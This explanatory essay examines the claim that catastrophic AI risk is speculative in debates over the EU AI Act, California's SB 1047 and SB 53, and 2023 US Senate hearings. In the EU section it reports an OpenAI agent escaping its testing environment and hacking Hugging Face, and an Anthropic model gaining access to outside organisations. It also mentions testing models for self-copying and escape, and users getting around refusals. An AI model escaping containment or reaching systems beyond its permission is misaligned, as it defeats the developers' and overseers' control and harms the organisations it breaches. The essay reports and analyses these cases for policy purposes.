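# Catastrophic AI Risk Called Speculative: The Argument in the EU, California and the US Congress

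## What frontier AI laws try to prevent, and what it means to call the danger speculative

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They aim to prevent disasters on a scale that AI has not yet caused, such as a small group making a biological weapon with a model's help, a cyberattack that takes down a power grid, or a model acting on its own in ways its developer cannot stop. The European Union adopted such rules in its AI Act in 2024. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The legislature then passed a narrower bill, SB 53, which became law in September 2025. Members of the US Congress have argued since 2023 over whether to write a federal law and whether to override the states' laws. In all three places, opponents have called the disasters speculative and said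 lawmakers should not burden an industry based on a hypothesis.

### Which models, and which harms

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested in the month of the veto, describes frontier models as the most capable foundation models at a given time. Foundation models take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can serve many different applications. A statute needs a more definite test than "most capable", because a developer has to know before training begins whether the law will apply. Lawmakers have therefore used the amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model as a proxy for capability.

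The European Commission's *Article 51*, the AI Act's rule for classifying models, sets the line at 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Above it the Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. SB 1047 set the line ten times higher and added a test of cost, as its final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lays out. SB 53 keeps the higher line and drops the cost test. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, has the fullest duties falling on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. (The same figure appears in SB 1047 with a different meaning: there it is an amount of damage.)

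| | EU AI Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 training operations | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Above 10^26 operations |
| Harm in view | "Systemic risk", with no figure | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
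| How likely | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects | "Unreasonable risk" | "Foreseeable and material risk" |

The harm thresholds are less exact than they look. SB 1047 never said how many casualties count as "mass" casualties. SB 53 sets a threshold of 50 people, but an earlier version of the bill, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it, required more than 100, so the number is a drafting choice rather than a natural boundary. Both texts also require the harm to come from one of several listed causes: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. SB 53 adds a model evading the control of its developer or user.

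In the EU's AI Act, by contrast, *Article 3* ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. *Recital 110*, which explains the term, lists weapons and loss of control alongside bias and disinformation, so the category includes some harms that are already occurring. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, has a narrower emphasis in practice. It has developers always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules, according to *EU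 AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a client notice from the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### Why a law would act before any harm

*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 as it stood in March 2024, points out that California law already makes people liable for injuries their carelessness causes. Liability applies after the harm is done, which suits a car crash better than an epidemic, since no developer could compensate the victims of an epidemic and no court could undo it. Releasing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, is also hard to reverse because nobody can recall the copies. SB 1047 therefore imposed its first duties before training, requiring the developer to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely,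 and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure.

Another, more mundane reason is that investigators can only read logs that somebody kept. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) observes that information about the events leading up to a serious incident is often scattered, and that people may overwrite or lose it before the developer learns that anything went wrong.

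Acting early also has drawbacks, according to the supporters' best sources. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in their international scientific report on AI safety, which Bommasani and colleagues adopt as their starting point. Measures based on thin evidence may turn out useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared if capabilities jump.

### Four objections

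Opponents of these laws tend to make several arguments at once, and the arguments need different things to succeed.

The speculation objection is the claim that a law targets harms for which there is no adequate evidence. Members of Congress made this objection to SB 1047 in a letter to Newsom. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, put it more carefully. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his view that regulators should take a new approach only once they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. That is a fair demand, and both California texts partly meet it by excluding harm from information that people could readily get elsewhere. This leaves only what specialists call uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the model. But a gap in the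 evidence is not enough reason to reject a bill. Objectors must also show that the bill's duties are heavy enough to need the evidence first, and that waiting for it is reasonably safe.

Others say that lawmakers should deal first with harms already occurring, such as discrimination and deepfakes. The evidence for present harms is indeed stronger. Bommasani and colleagues count scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations among the harms with established evidence, and put AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among those where the evidence is unclear but growing. But the urgency of present harms is a reason to reject a bill on catastrophic risk only if that bill would use up hearing time, money or enforcement staff that other bills need. It was not obvious that bills competed in this way in California in spring 2024, when the state's Senate Judiciary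 Committee noted dozens of AI bills moving through the legislature together. A strict demand for evidence can also block action on present harms. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at Stanford, dismissed action on AI discrimination because there had not been "massive evidence" of it.

The uses-not-models argument is that law should govern what people do with AI, not how developers build general models. It can hold even if the danger is real, but only if rules on users would stop the harm in time, or would stop as much of it as rules on developers at lower cost. This is plausible for a biased hiring tool, because the employer is easy to find, can pay a fine, and can switch the tool off. It is much less plausible for someone building a weapon, who is already committing a grave crime and has accepted the consequences. And if a model evades its user's control, there may be no culpable use to punish.

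A final objection is that people who warn of catastrophe benefit from the warning. Critics usually allege regulatory capture, in which large AI companies talk up catastrophe to obtain rules that they can afford and competitors cannot. For this to count against a bill, critics have to show that the bill's text gives large companies an advantage. A revenue threshold like SB 53's makes that harder to show because smaller developers get lighter duties, but fixed costs still burden the largest firms least. People who doubt the danger can have interests too. Casper and colleagues report that five of the seventeen researchers behind a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article did not disclose, and they compare demands for more proof with the tobacco industry's. Interests on either side are a reason to check the claims, but they don't show whether the danger is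 real.

All four objections can be true together, and each can hold even if the others fail. If a laboratory showed that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, that would seriously weaken the speculation objection. Someone could still hold that deepfakes deserve the next bill, that the law should punish the person who misuses a model, or that the proposed rule favored incumbents. But an opponent who says both that the harm is imaginary and that the law should punish whoever causes it is using the second argument as a fallback, since it matters only if the first is wrong.

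### Three meanings of "speculative"

The word itself covers three different complaints.

Calling the danger speculative can mean that no instance of it has occurred. This is the easiest claim to check and the weakest reason not to act. Bommasani and colleagues respond that nobody has to watch a nuclear bomb explode to predict reliably, from physics, that it would do enormous harm.

Calling a danger speculative can mean that nobody can describe the steps from a model to the disaster. For weapons and cyberattacks, the steps are easy to describe because people already make such weapons and carry out such attacks, and the open question is how much a model helps. The route through loss of control is more contested because it depends on how future systems will behave. SB 53's definition requires a risk to be "foreseeable and material", so it would seem to exclude the most speculative dangers, those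 that nobody could trace to a model.

Calling the danger speculative can also mean that no one can estimate its probability, which is the critics' strongest argument. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways. Induction needs a reference class, a set of similar past events, and human extinction through AI has none. Deduction needs a reliable theory, which is also missing. That leaves personal judgment, and those estimates vary widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among forecasters with strong records. The upper-quartile estimate among the experts was at least 100 times the lower-quartile estimate among the forecasters.

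Their contrast case is an asteroid strike, which is speculative in the first of the three senses but not in the other two. Nobody has recorded an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers can still estimate the odds because they know the mechanism and can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts.

The argument is about extinction, a limit its admirers sometimes miss. The California laws concern events many orders of magnitude smaller. Accidents and attacks that cost a billion dollars happen in other fields, and insurers price them, so imperfect reference classes exist. People can dispute whether those classes apply to AI, but that is a more ordinary dispute than one about human extinction.

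### What a clean record can and cannot show

Supporters often reply that a small chance of a very large loss can justify a modest cost. Suppose, for example, that an AI disaster would cost $1 billion, and that a law that entirely prevented it would cost developers a total of $2 million a year. The expected yearly loss without the law is $1 billion multiplied by the probability of the disaster in a given year.

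| Yearly odds | Expected yearly loss | Does the $2 million pay? | Chance of three years without a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 million | Yes, five times over | 97.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | No, it costs twice the benefit | 99.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 | No, it costs 200 times the benefit | 99.997% |

The law breaks even at odds of 1 in 500. In general, the break-even odds are *C* / (*rL*), where *C* is the yearly cost, *L* is the loss and *r* is the share of the risk that the law removes. A law that removed only a tenth of the risk would need odds of 1 in 50 to break even, and would fall short even in the table's top row.

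So the expected-loss reply works only if there is some reason to think the odds of disaster are higher than 1 in 500. At 1 in 1,000, the same formula counts against the law. Assuming a larger loss does not remove the need for such a reason. A $1 trillion loss at odds of 1 in 100,000 again comes to $10 million a year, and a supporter could justify almost any rule by naming ever larger disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint applies most strongly to that kind of argument. They also show why a forecaster's track record cannot supply the missing odds. Suppose one forecaster is perfect, and another is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1 percent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better.

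An opponent who uses the arithmetic needs an upper limit on the yearly odds, and "it has not happened" does not provide one. The last column of the table shows that three years without a catastrophe are very nearly certain in every row, so observing them barely helps in choosing between the rows. At 95 percent confidence, three such years rule out only yearly odds above about 63 percent. Ruling out 1 in 500 would take about 1,500 years without a catastrophe, and even that assumes constant odds, whereas each year's models are more capable than the last. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth in 1986. By the same calculation, those nine flights ruled out only a failure rate above roughly 28 percent per flight.

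The years without a catastrophe do not strengthen the supporters' case either, since they are just as consistent with odds of zero. Any useful bound on the odds has to come from other evidence, such as tests of whether a model helps a novice more than a search engine does, attempts to break its safeguards, or counts of attempted attacks. This evidence will be rough, and in this example an error of a factor of ten is enough to reverse the conclusion.

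The sum also counts prevention as the law's only benefit, though a duty to test and report also produces information about how likely the harm is. Casper and colleagues base their case on this point. They separate substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with a model, from process rules, which govern how the developer works, for instance by requiring risk assessments and incident reports. They argue that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt a process rule. They offer little measurement to support their claim that the downside of registering large models is practically negligible. Still, their distinction considerably weakens the speculation objection to laws that mainly require disclosure, such as SB 53. It is less useful in defending SB 1047, which would also have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed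 an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

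## The EU AI Act: the claim that risk lies in uses and not in models

The European Commission designed the AI Act around uses. It proposed the law in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and based a maker's duties on the purpose of its AI system. The final law keeps this scheme, and the Commission's *AI Act* page sets out its four levels. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. Most of its obligations apply to high-risk uses, which include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. Chatbots and similar systems must meet some transparency requirements, and the law leaves nearly all other uses unregulated.

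A general-purpose model is hard to classify under this scheme because it has no single purpose. The same model can sort job applications at one company and write birthday cards at another. If the law ignores the model until someone builds a product on it, the company that trained it has no obligations. But grading the model by its most dangerous possible use would make almost every chatbot high-risk.

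*Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes two attempts by EU lawmakers to extend the AI Act's high-risk rules. In late 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed applying some of those rules to general-purpose systems and left the Commission to settle the hard questions later. In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who were steering the bill through Parliament, proposed classing any system that writes complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative member, reasonably objected that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all".

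In June 2023 Parliament stopped trying to grade models as if they were products and gave foundation models their own article. It would require developers to account to the authorities for reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The list does not mention weapons or loss of control. The European debate was mostly about where in the supply chain to place duties, and catastrophic risk came up less than it later did in California.

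### The breakdown of November 2023

Parliament, the Council and the Commission had to negotiate the final text behind closed doors. On 5 November Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed a narrower version of Parliament's idea, with a stricter tier for "high-impact" models only. According to *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023), developers in that tier would have had to red-team a model before release, by having testers try to make it misbehave, and to accept outside audits afterwards.

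The talks broke down on 10 November (Tech Policy Press dates the clash to the 9th). France and Germany, supported by Italy, now opposed binding rules on foundation models of any size, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, told IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that when he left the room he would have given the proposal a chance of "maybe 0% or 10%". Benifei was soon discussing a fallback that would leave models out of the text and address them in later implementing rules, though he told Agence Europe, in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, that he did not want this.

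Italy, France and Germany circulated their alternative, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), on 18 November. Its central claim is that "the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology. The three governments asked for "mandatory self-regulation" under a code of conduct. Each developer would publish a model card with information such as the model's size, intended use, limits, and results from bias studies and red-teaming. An AI governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could set up a system of penalties, after an impact assessment, only if developers repeatedly broke the code during an observation period of unstated length and did not correct the breaches. A Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war" in Euractiv's *France, Germany,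 Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023).

| | Models covered | Main duties | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | All foundation models, with more for generative ones | Account for foreseeable risks; summarise copyrighted training data | Yes |
| Spanish presidency, November 2023 | A stricter tier for "high-impact" models | Red-teaming before release, audits after it | Yes |
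| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | All foundation models, with no tiers | Model cards under a code of conduct | No sanctions at first |
| Final Act, 2024 | All general-purpose models, with more for those posing systemic risk | Transparency for all; the upper tier must also assess and reduce systemic risks | Yes, with fines since August 2026 |

The three governments did not fully follow their own principle. They wanted developers to report a model's capabilities and secure it against abuse, but there would be little reason to red-team a model if all the risk lay in its applications. Their real objection was to the stricter tier and the penalties.

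### The case for regulating uses

Arthur Mensch, head of the French start-up Mistral AI, had made the argument more boldly a few weeks earlier. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reports him describing Mistral's models as a tool, "almost as a programming language", and holding application makers responsible for safe distribution. Mistral had just released its first model, Mistral 7B, with no moderation built in. It would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which the main American models refused to do. Mensch said this was not a mistake. He thought the best route to safety was a model that could answer anything, which application makers would then restrict with the help of tools from Mistral.

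In November Mensch turned this into an argument about law, in a statement available on the programmer Simon Willison's site. He said that when people write malware in the programming language C, governments ban malware and strengthen networks but do not regulate C. He argued that language models are a more abstract way of programming a computer, and that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework".

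This claim has considerable merit. Safety has a definite meaning for a product with a known purpose. A bank, for example, can test whether its loan software treats applicants fairly because it knows who applies and how a wrong decision would harm them. The developer of a general model doesn't know whom the model will affect or how its errors would harm them. A duty to foresee every use is either empty or so broad that it burdens harmless uses along with dangerous ones. Rules on uses also stay relevant as technology changes, since a ban on social scoring applies whatever technology does the scoring. Such rules can put indirect pressure on developers too. According to TubeGraph's automatic summary of a podcast interview, Mensch said that application makers who must answer for their products will demand models they can control, so developers will have to compete on safety.

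The argument also suited the interests of those who made it. Mistral was months old and had 22 employees, but its lobbyist was Cédric O, France's former secretary of state for digital affairs. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that in 2022, while in office, O said "we need more regulation" of AI, even if that meant a different framework from the American one. By 2023 he was a co-founding adviser to Mistral and held shares in it, and French senators criticised the conflict of interest. He helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs. He wrote that the rules on foundation models would in effect prohibit European language models, and according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* he warned that the Act could kill Mistral. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha also told officials that the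 law should cover only applications, and it met ministers and state secretaries twelve times between June and November.

Larger firms had made this argument earlier. Minutes obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory show that Microsoft urged the Commission in March 2023 to focus regulation on the risk of applications "and not on the technology", and OpenAI had argued the same before ChatGPT appeared. When Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024, Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether the start-up had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. Corporate Europe Observatory reports this suspicion but does not show that it is true.

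On 23 November, European trade associations backed the three governments in DigitalEurope's *Joint statement* (2023), which asked lawmakers not to regulate foundation models "out of existence". Their technical objection that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact" deserved an answer. The statement also put the cost of compliance for a company of 50 people at well over €300,000, but that is the cost of bringing one AI-enabled product to market. It comes largely from the Act's rules that grade products by use, which the associations wanted to keep, so exempting model developers would not have removed it.

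### What they said about catastrophe

Neither the three governments nor the trade associations mentioned catastrophic risk. O's objections were about cost and competitiveness. In 2023 most Europeans who argued that risk lies in uses and not in models seem to have felt no need to take a view on how dangerous AI would become.

Mensch is the exception. His remark that nothing in the models' behaviour justified new rules is a mild form of the speculation objection, and later evidence can overturn it because it is a claim about behaviour. He has since gone further. In April 2024 he called the industry's talk of AI surpassing humans a "very religious" fascination (Fortune, 2024). In February 2026 he said that extreme risks were "still science fiction", according to the press report *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. He put present harms first, arguing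 that the real near-term danger was mass influence on how people think and vote. He also accused the companies that talked about extreme risks of self-interest, saying that they were the ones with the tools for such influence.

Some of Mensch's opponents make the same accusation. AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society group that wanted a stronger Act, argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that warnings of catastrophe served the big companies and helped weaken the law. But in the fight over foundation models, the company that pushed hardest for an exemption dismissed such warnings.

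### Who is able to reduce the risk

Supporters of rules on models mostly answered that firms building on a model have limited control over it. Such a firm usually reaches the model over the internet, sending text and getting text back. It can write instructions, filter what goes in and out, and turn away suspicious customers, but it cannot see what the developer trained the model on or retrain it. *Protect the EU AI Act*, by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, gives the example of a model trained on skewed data, which will tend to produce skewed answers whatever the product's maker does. A flaw in the model also turns up in every product built on it, and the Institute argues that nobody downstream could trace it. The European Digital SME Alliance, which speaks for 45,000 businesses, complained that small firms would bear the cost of trying.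 Bareis argues that the three-country plan would have moved compliance and liability costs from the largest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies.

Suppose a flaw costs a model's developer *F* to fix, and costs the maker of each product built on the model *d* to work around. With *n* such products, fixing the flaw at the source is cheaper whenever *F* < *nd*. If the fix costs €2 million and each workaround €10,000, the costs are equal at 200 products, and a popular model can have thousands. The same inequality supports Mensch's position when a hazard is specific to one use. If only a maker of medical software needs a model to refuse questions about doses, *n* is 1, and it would be wasteful to make the developer impose the refusal on everyone.

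The argument that risk lies in uses and not in models is right about hazards that arise in the product, which make up most of the Act's high-risk list. But it is wrong about hazards that come with the model, such as help with a cyberattack or a weapon.

Open-weight models complicate the reply. Mistral's customers could download its model, examine it and retrain it, so companies downstream may sometimes be able to repair a model, though a small firm might not know what to look for. But a model that anyone can download also reaches people who have no product and no customers. A person who runs Mistral 7B at home and asks it for bomb instructions is, in Mensch's terms, both the application maker and the user. The job of adding safeguards then falls to the person who least wants them.

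The developer can also act before an application maker can. In spring 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model generally because it feared attackers would use it to exploit software flaws. Instead, it brought together technology and security firms to patch them. It also briefed the Commission on the model's capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. No application maker could have made that decision, because no application existed yet. But Anthropic acted voluntarily, and a supporter of binding rules would point out that the next developer might decide otherwise.

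### How far a model resembles a programming language

Mensch's comparison holds in several ways. Both C and a language model are general tools with far more harmless uses than harmful ones. Their makers could not list what people would do with them. In 2023 the effects of both also depended mostly on what a person did, since a chatbot wrote text and a human decided whether to act on it.

The first problem with comparing a model to a C compiler is that a model can supply knowledge the user lacks. A compiler turns C code into instructions a machine can run, so the programmer must already have worked out the attack. A model can do some of that work, and the amount it adds is called uplift. Mistral 7B's bomb instructions show that the model had no filter, but they are poor evidence of uplift because such instructions were available elsewhere.

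Another difference is that a compiler cannot refuse to build malware, because it cannot tell malware from other code, whereas Mistral's competitors had trained their models to refuse the bomb question. Such refusals are imperfect, and users can often persuade a model to answer anyway or, with open weights, train the refusals away. Still, a model's developer can do something about misuse that the designers of C could not, which weakens the inference from "we don't regulate C" to "we shouldn't regulate models".

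Large models are also less predictable than C. A published standard defines how C behaves, apart from some well-known gaps, but nobody writes a specification of what a large model can do. Its developer finds out by testing, and sometimes finds out late. A duty to test therefore makes good sense for large models, though it would make little sense for C.

Mensch also compared a model to an engine, and said that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage". EU law does regulate some engines before anyone installs them, by setting emission limits for those in diggers and similar machinery. The argument's widest gap has opened since 2023, as companies have begun to run models as agents that take long series of actions by themselves. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that in summer 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and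 hacked Hugging Face, a rival platform. There was no customer or application maker to hold responsible. A defender of the argument could answer that running a test is also a use, and that computer-crime law already forbids breaking into other people's systems. But then the model's developer is the user who has to take care, and the argument no longer separates rules on uses from rules on models.

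### The December compromise

The negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December 2023, after about 36 hours of talks. AIPressRoom's *EU 'final' talks to fix AI rules to run into second day*, a repost of a TechCrunch report on a leaked draft, noted that lawmakers had kept parts of the tiered approach despite Mistral's push for a complete exemption. All developers of general-purpose models would have to meet some transparency requirements. Developers of models that posed systemic risk would also have to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

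The computing threshold partly answered the trade associations' complaint about measurement, since regulators can count training operations. It also kept the upper tier very small. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold. The group regarded the deal as a victory for the big companies because negotiators had deleted most of the binding duties that Parliament wanted, including fundamental-rights checks. The side that wanted to regulate uses rather than models had largely won for models below the threshold but lost for the most capable ones. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, describes the law as grading systems by risk and models by capability.

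Mistral soon found the final Act acceptable. Mensch told Le Monde that it was "perfectly manageable", and the head of Aleph Alpha called it fine. A year later, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* that Mensch still thought the law too focused on technology but did not consider it Europe's biggest problem. These reactions suggest that duties on models as such did not threaten Mistral, though they do not prove O's warning false, since he was attacking a stricter text than the one that passed.

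### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties on the top tier in general terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice. Nine experts ran the drafting of the code's safety part, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. They went through four drafts in about ten months and held more than ten workshops with model developers. The speaker presents the workshops as a sign of quality. The lobby watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl saw the same access as a structural advantage for large companies, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

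France, Germany and Italy had asked for a similarly named code to replace binding rules. The 2025 Code is instead one way of complying with binding rules, so a company that declines to sign must still meet them and show by other means that it does. Signing does not guarantee compliance either. According to the European Parliament's timeline, only formal European standards create a presumption that a developer complies, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

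Of the four risks that signatories must always assess, loss of control fits worst with the idea that danger lies in uses.

Meta was the most prominent company to refuse to sign the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential lobbying paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". When the final version appeared in July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the company would not sign because the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. These complaints are about scope and do not amount to a claim that the listed dangers are hypothetical. Elon Musk's xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright, which suggests that it did not see the catastrophic risks as the weak part of the document.

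Mistral signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, so it had already agreed to assess its most capable models for loss of control when Mensch, its head, made his "science fiction" remark in February 2026. The danger he takes seriously, the manipulation of voters, is close to another risk on the code's list.

### Rules on models in force, rules on uses delayed

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The high-risk rules, the core of the original design, were due to apply in August 2026, but the bodies writing the technical standards missed their deadlines, and member states were slow to set up their authorities. Talks on a postponement collapsed in spring 2026, when the centre-right in Parliament, with German backing, wanted machinery and medical devices to follow their own sectoral laws instead. Negotiators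 later reached a deal, and Parliament approved the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The rules for hiring tools, credit scoring and similar systems now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products in August 2028. The package also added a ban on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent, which has been in force since 2 December 2026.

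The delay is some evidence against the claim that rules on uses are more practical. Those rules involve many companies, dozens of technical standards and 27 sets of national authorities, whereas the strictest rules on models concern a handful of developers and one office in Brussels. But politics also contributed to the delay, and enforcement against developers has only begun. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect.

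According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, a remark that *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) described as new for Brussels. The Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, and by October it had asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic about a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a report that the Office was still asking how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since.

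Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree over whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the duties fall on developers who place a model on the EU market, and a model still in testing may not be on any market. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain reads the Act more broadly, as covering a model's whole life, including pre-training (the first, large-scale stage of training), if the developer plans to offer it in the EU. Microsoft had asked negotiators in 2023 to exempt foundation models that their developers had not placed on the market. Under the narrower reading, the Act would not cover a model that escapes during testing.

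## Warnings of catastrophe before Congress, 2023 to 2025

The people building the most capable models raised the subject of catastrophe with Congress before it had any bill on the subject. They spoke mostly to one panel, the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it in 2023 and 2024, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The panel's September 2024 hearing was its sixth on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a notice from Blumenthal's office.

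No senator at the hearings of May and July 2023 disputed that AI could cause a catastrophe. They usually asked about something else.

### Altman's worst fear

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified on 16 May 2023, six months after his company released ChatGPT. He suggested that the government license and test models above some threshold of capability. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

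The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record, opens with Blumenthal playing a clone of his own voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. He then listed harms that people had already suffered, including housing discrimination, fraud and deepfakes, and said that perhaps his biggest nightmare was the loss of millions of jobs.

Blumenthal read out an old sentence of Altman's, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman did not correct him, and replied that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was a tool and not a creature, that it did tasks and not whole jobs, and that the jobs of the future would be better. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, talked about retraining workers.

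The third witness, Gary Marcus, brought the conversation back to Altman's worst fear. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI, said he did not think it was employment, and noted that Altman had never told the senators what it was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in many ways. He did not mention extinction, and Blumenthal did not ask again.

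Altman had written the plain sentence that the senator seemed to misunderstand, and he had two chances to explain it.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, came closest to the subject that day. He asked the witnesses to assume that the AI community had a "berserk wing" that could use the technology to kill everyone, and to name two or three rules they would make in response. Their answers were the most concrete of the hearing. Marcus wanted a safety review before any wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs, and an agency that could recall a product afterwards. Altman wanted a licensing agency, independent audits, and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Montgomery wanted companies to disclose their training data and Congress to define the riskiest uses. Kennedy then asked Altman whether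 he would be qualified to administer such rules and whether he made a lot of money, but did not ask how likely the berserk wing was or what evidence there was for it.

Senators had little evidence to ask Altman about, and a sceptic who called the danger speculative could have accepted nearly everything he said. He gave no date for the dangerous systems beyond "maybe not super far". When Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked which capabilities should trigger a licence, Altman suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents, but he cited no test showing that a model was close to either. He also told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that the licensing scheme was not meant for what models could do at the time.

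Towards the end, Hawley read out his running list of the risks of AI: lost jobs, invaded privacy, manipulated behaviour, manipulated opinions and damaged elections. He asked, "Did I miss anything?", and nobody added catastrophe. He had introduced the job losses by saying "this isn't speculative" and citing 7,800 positions at IBM, though he also said IBM was only "potentially" cutting them.

Marcus had said a little earlier that the hearing had hardly touched on long-term risk, though he did not think the technology was there yet. Altman said it was appropriate to spend most of the time on current risks, but asked the senators to make time for later ones too. Accounts written that day suggest that few people noticed the omission. A memo by the law firm Akin Gump (2023) lists the committee's concerns as intellectual property, disinformation, privacy, and economic and job security. Senator Josh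 Hawley's press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), put election integrity and company liability in its headline.

### Uses, lawsuits and captured agencies

Montgomery told the Senate that "AI is just a tool" and that Congress should regulate particular uses of it rather than the models themselves, six months before France, Germany and Italy made the same argument in Brussels. Hirono objected that the same system could write a joke or help with an election fraud, and that it was unclear how a rule based on uses would distinguish them. One answer is that the law can punish the fraud and ignore the joke, as it already does when people use word processors, but this helps only where punishment afterwards is enough.

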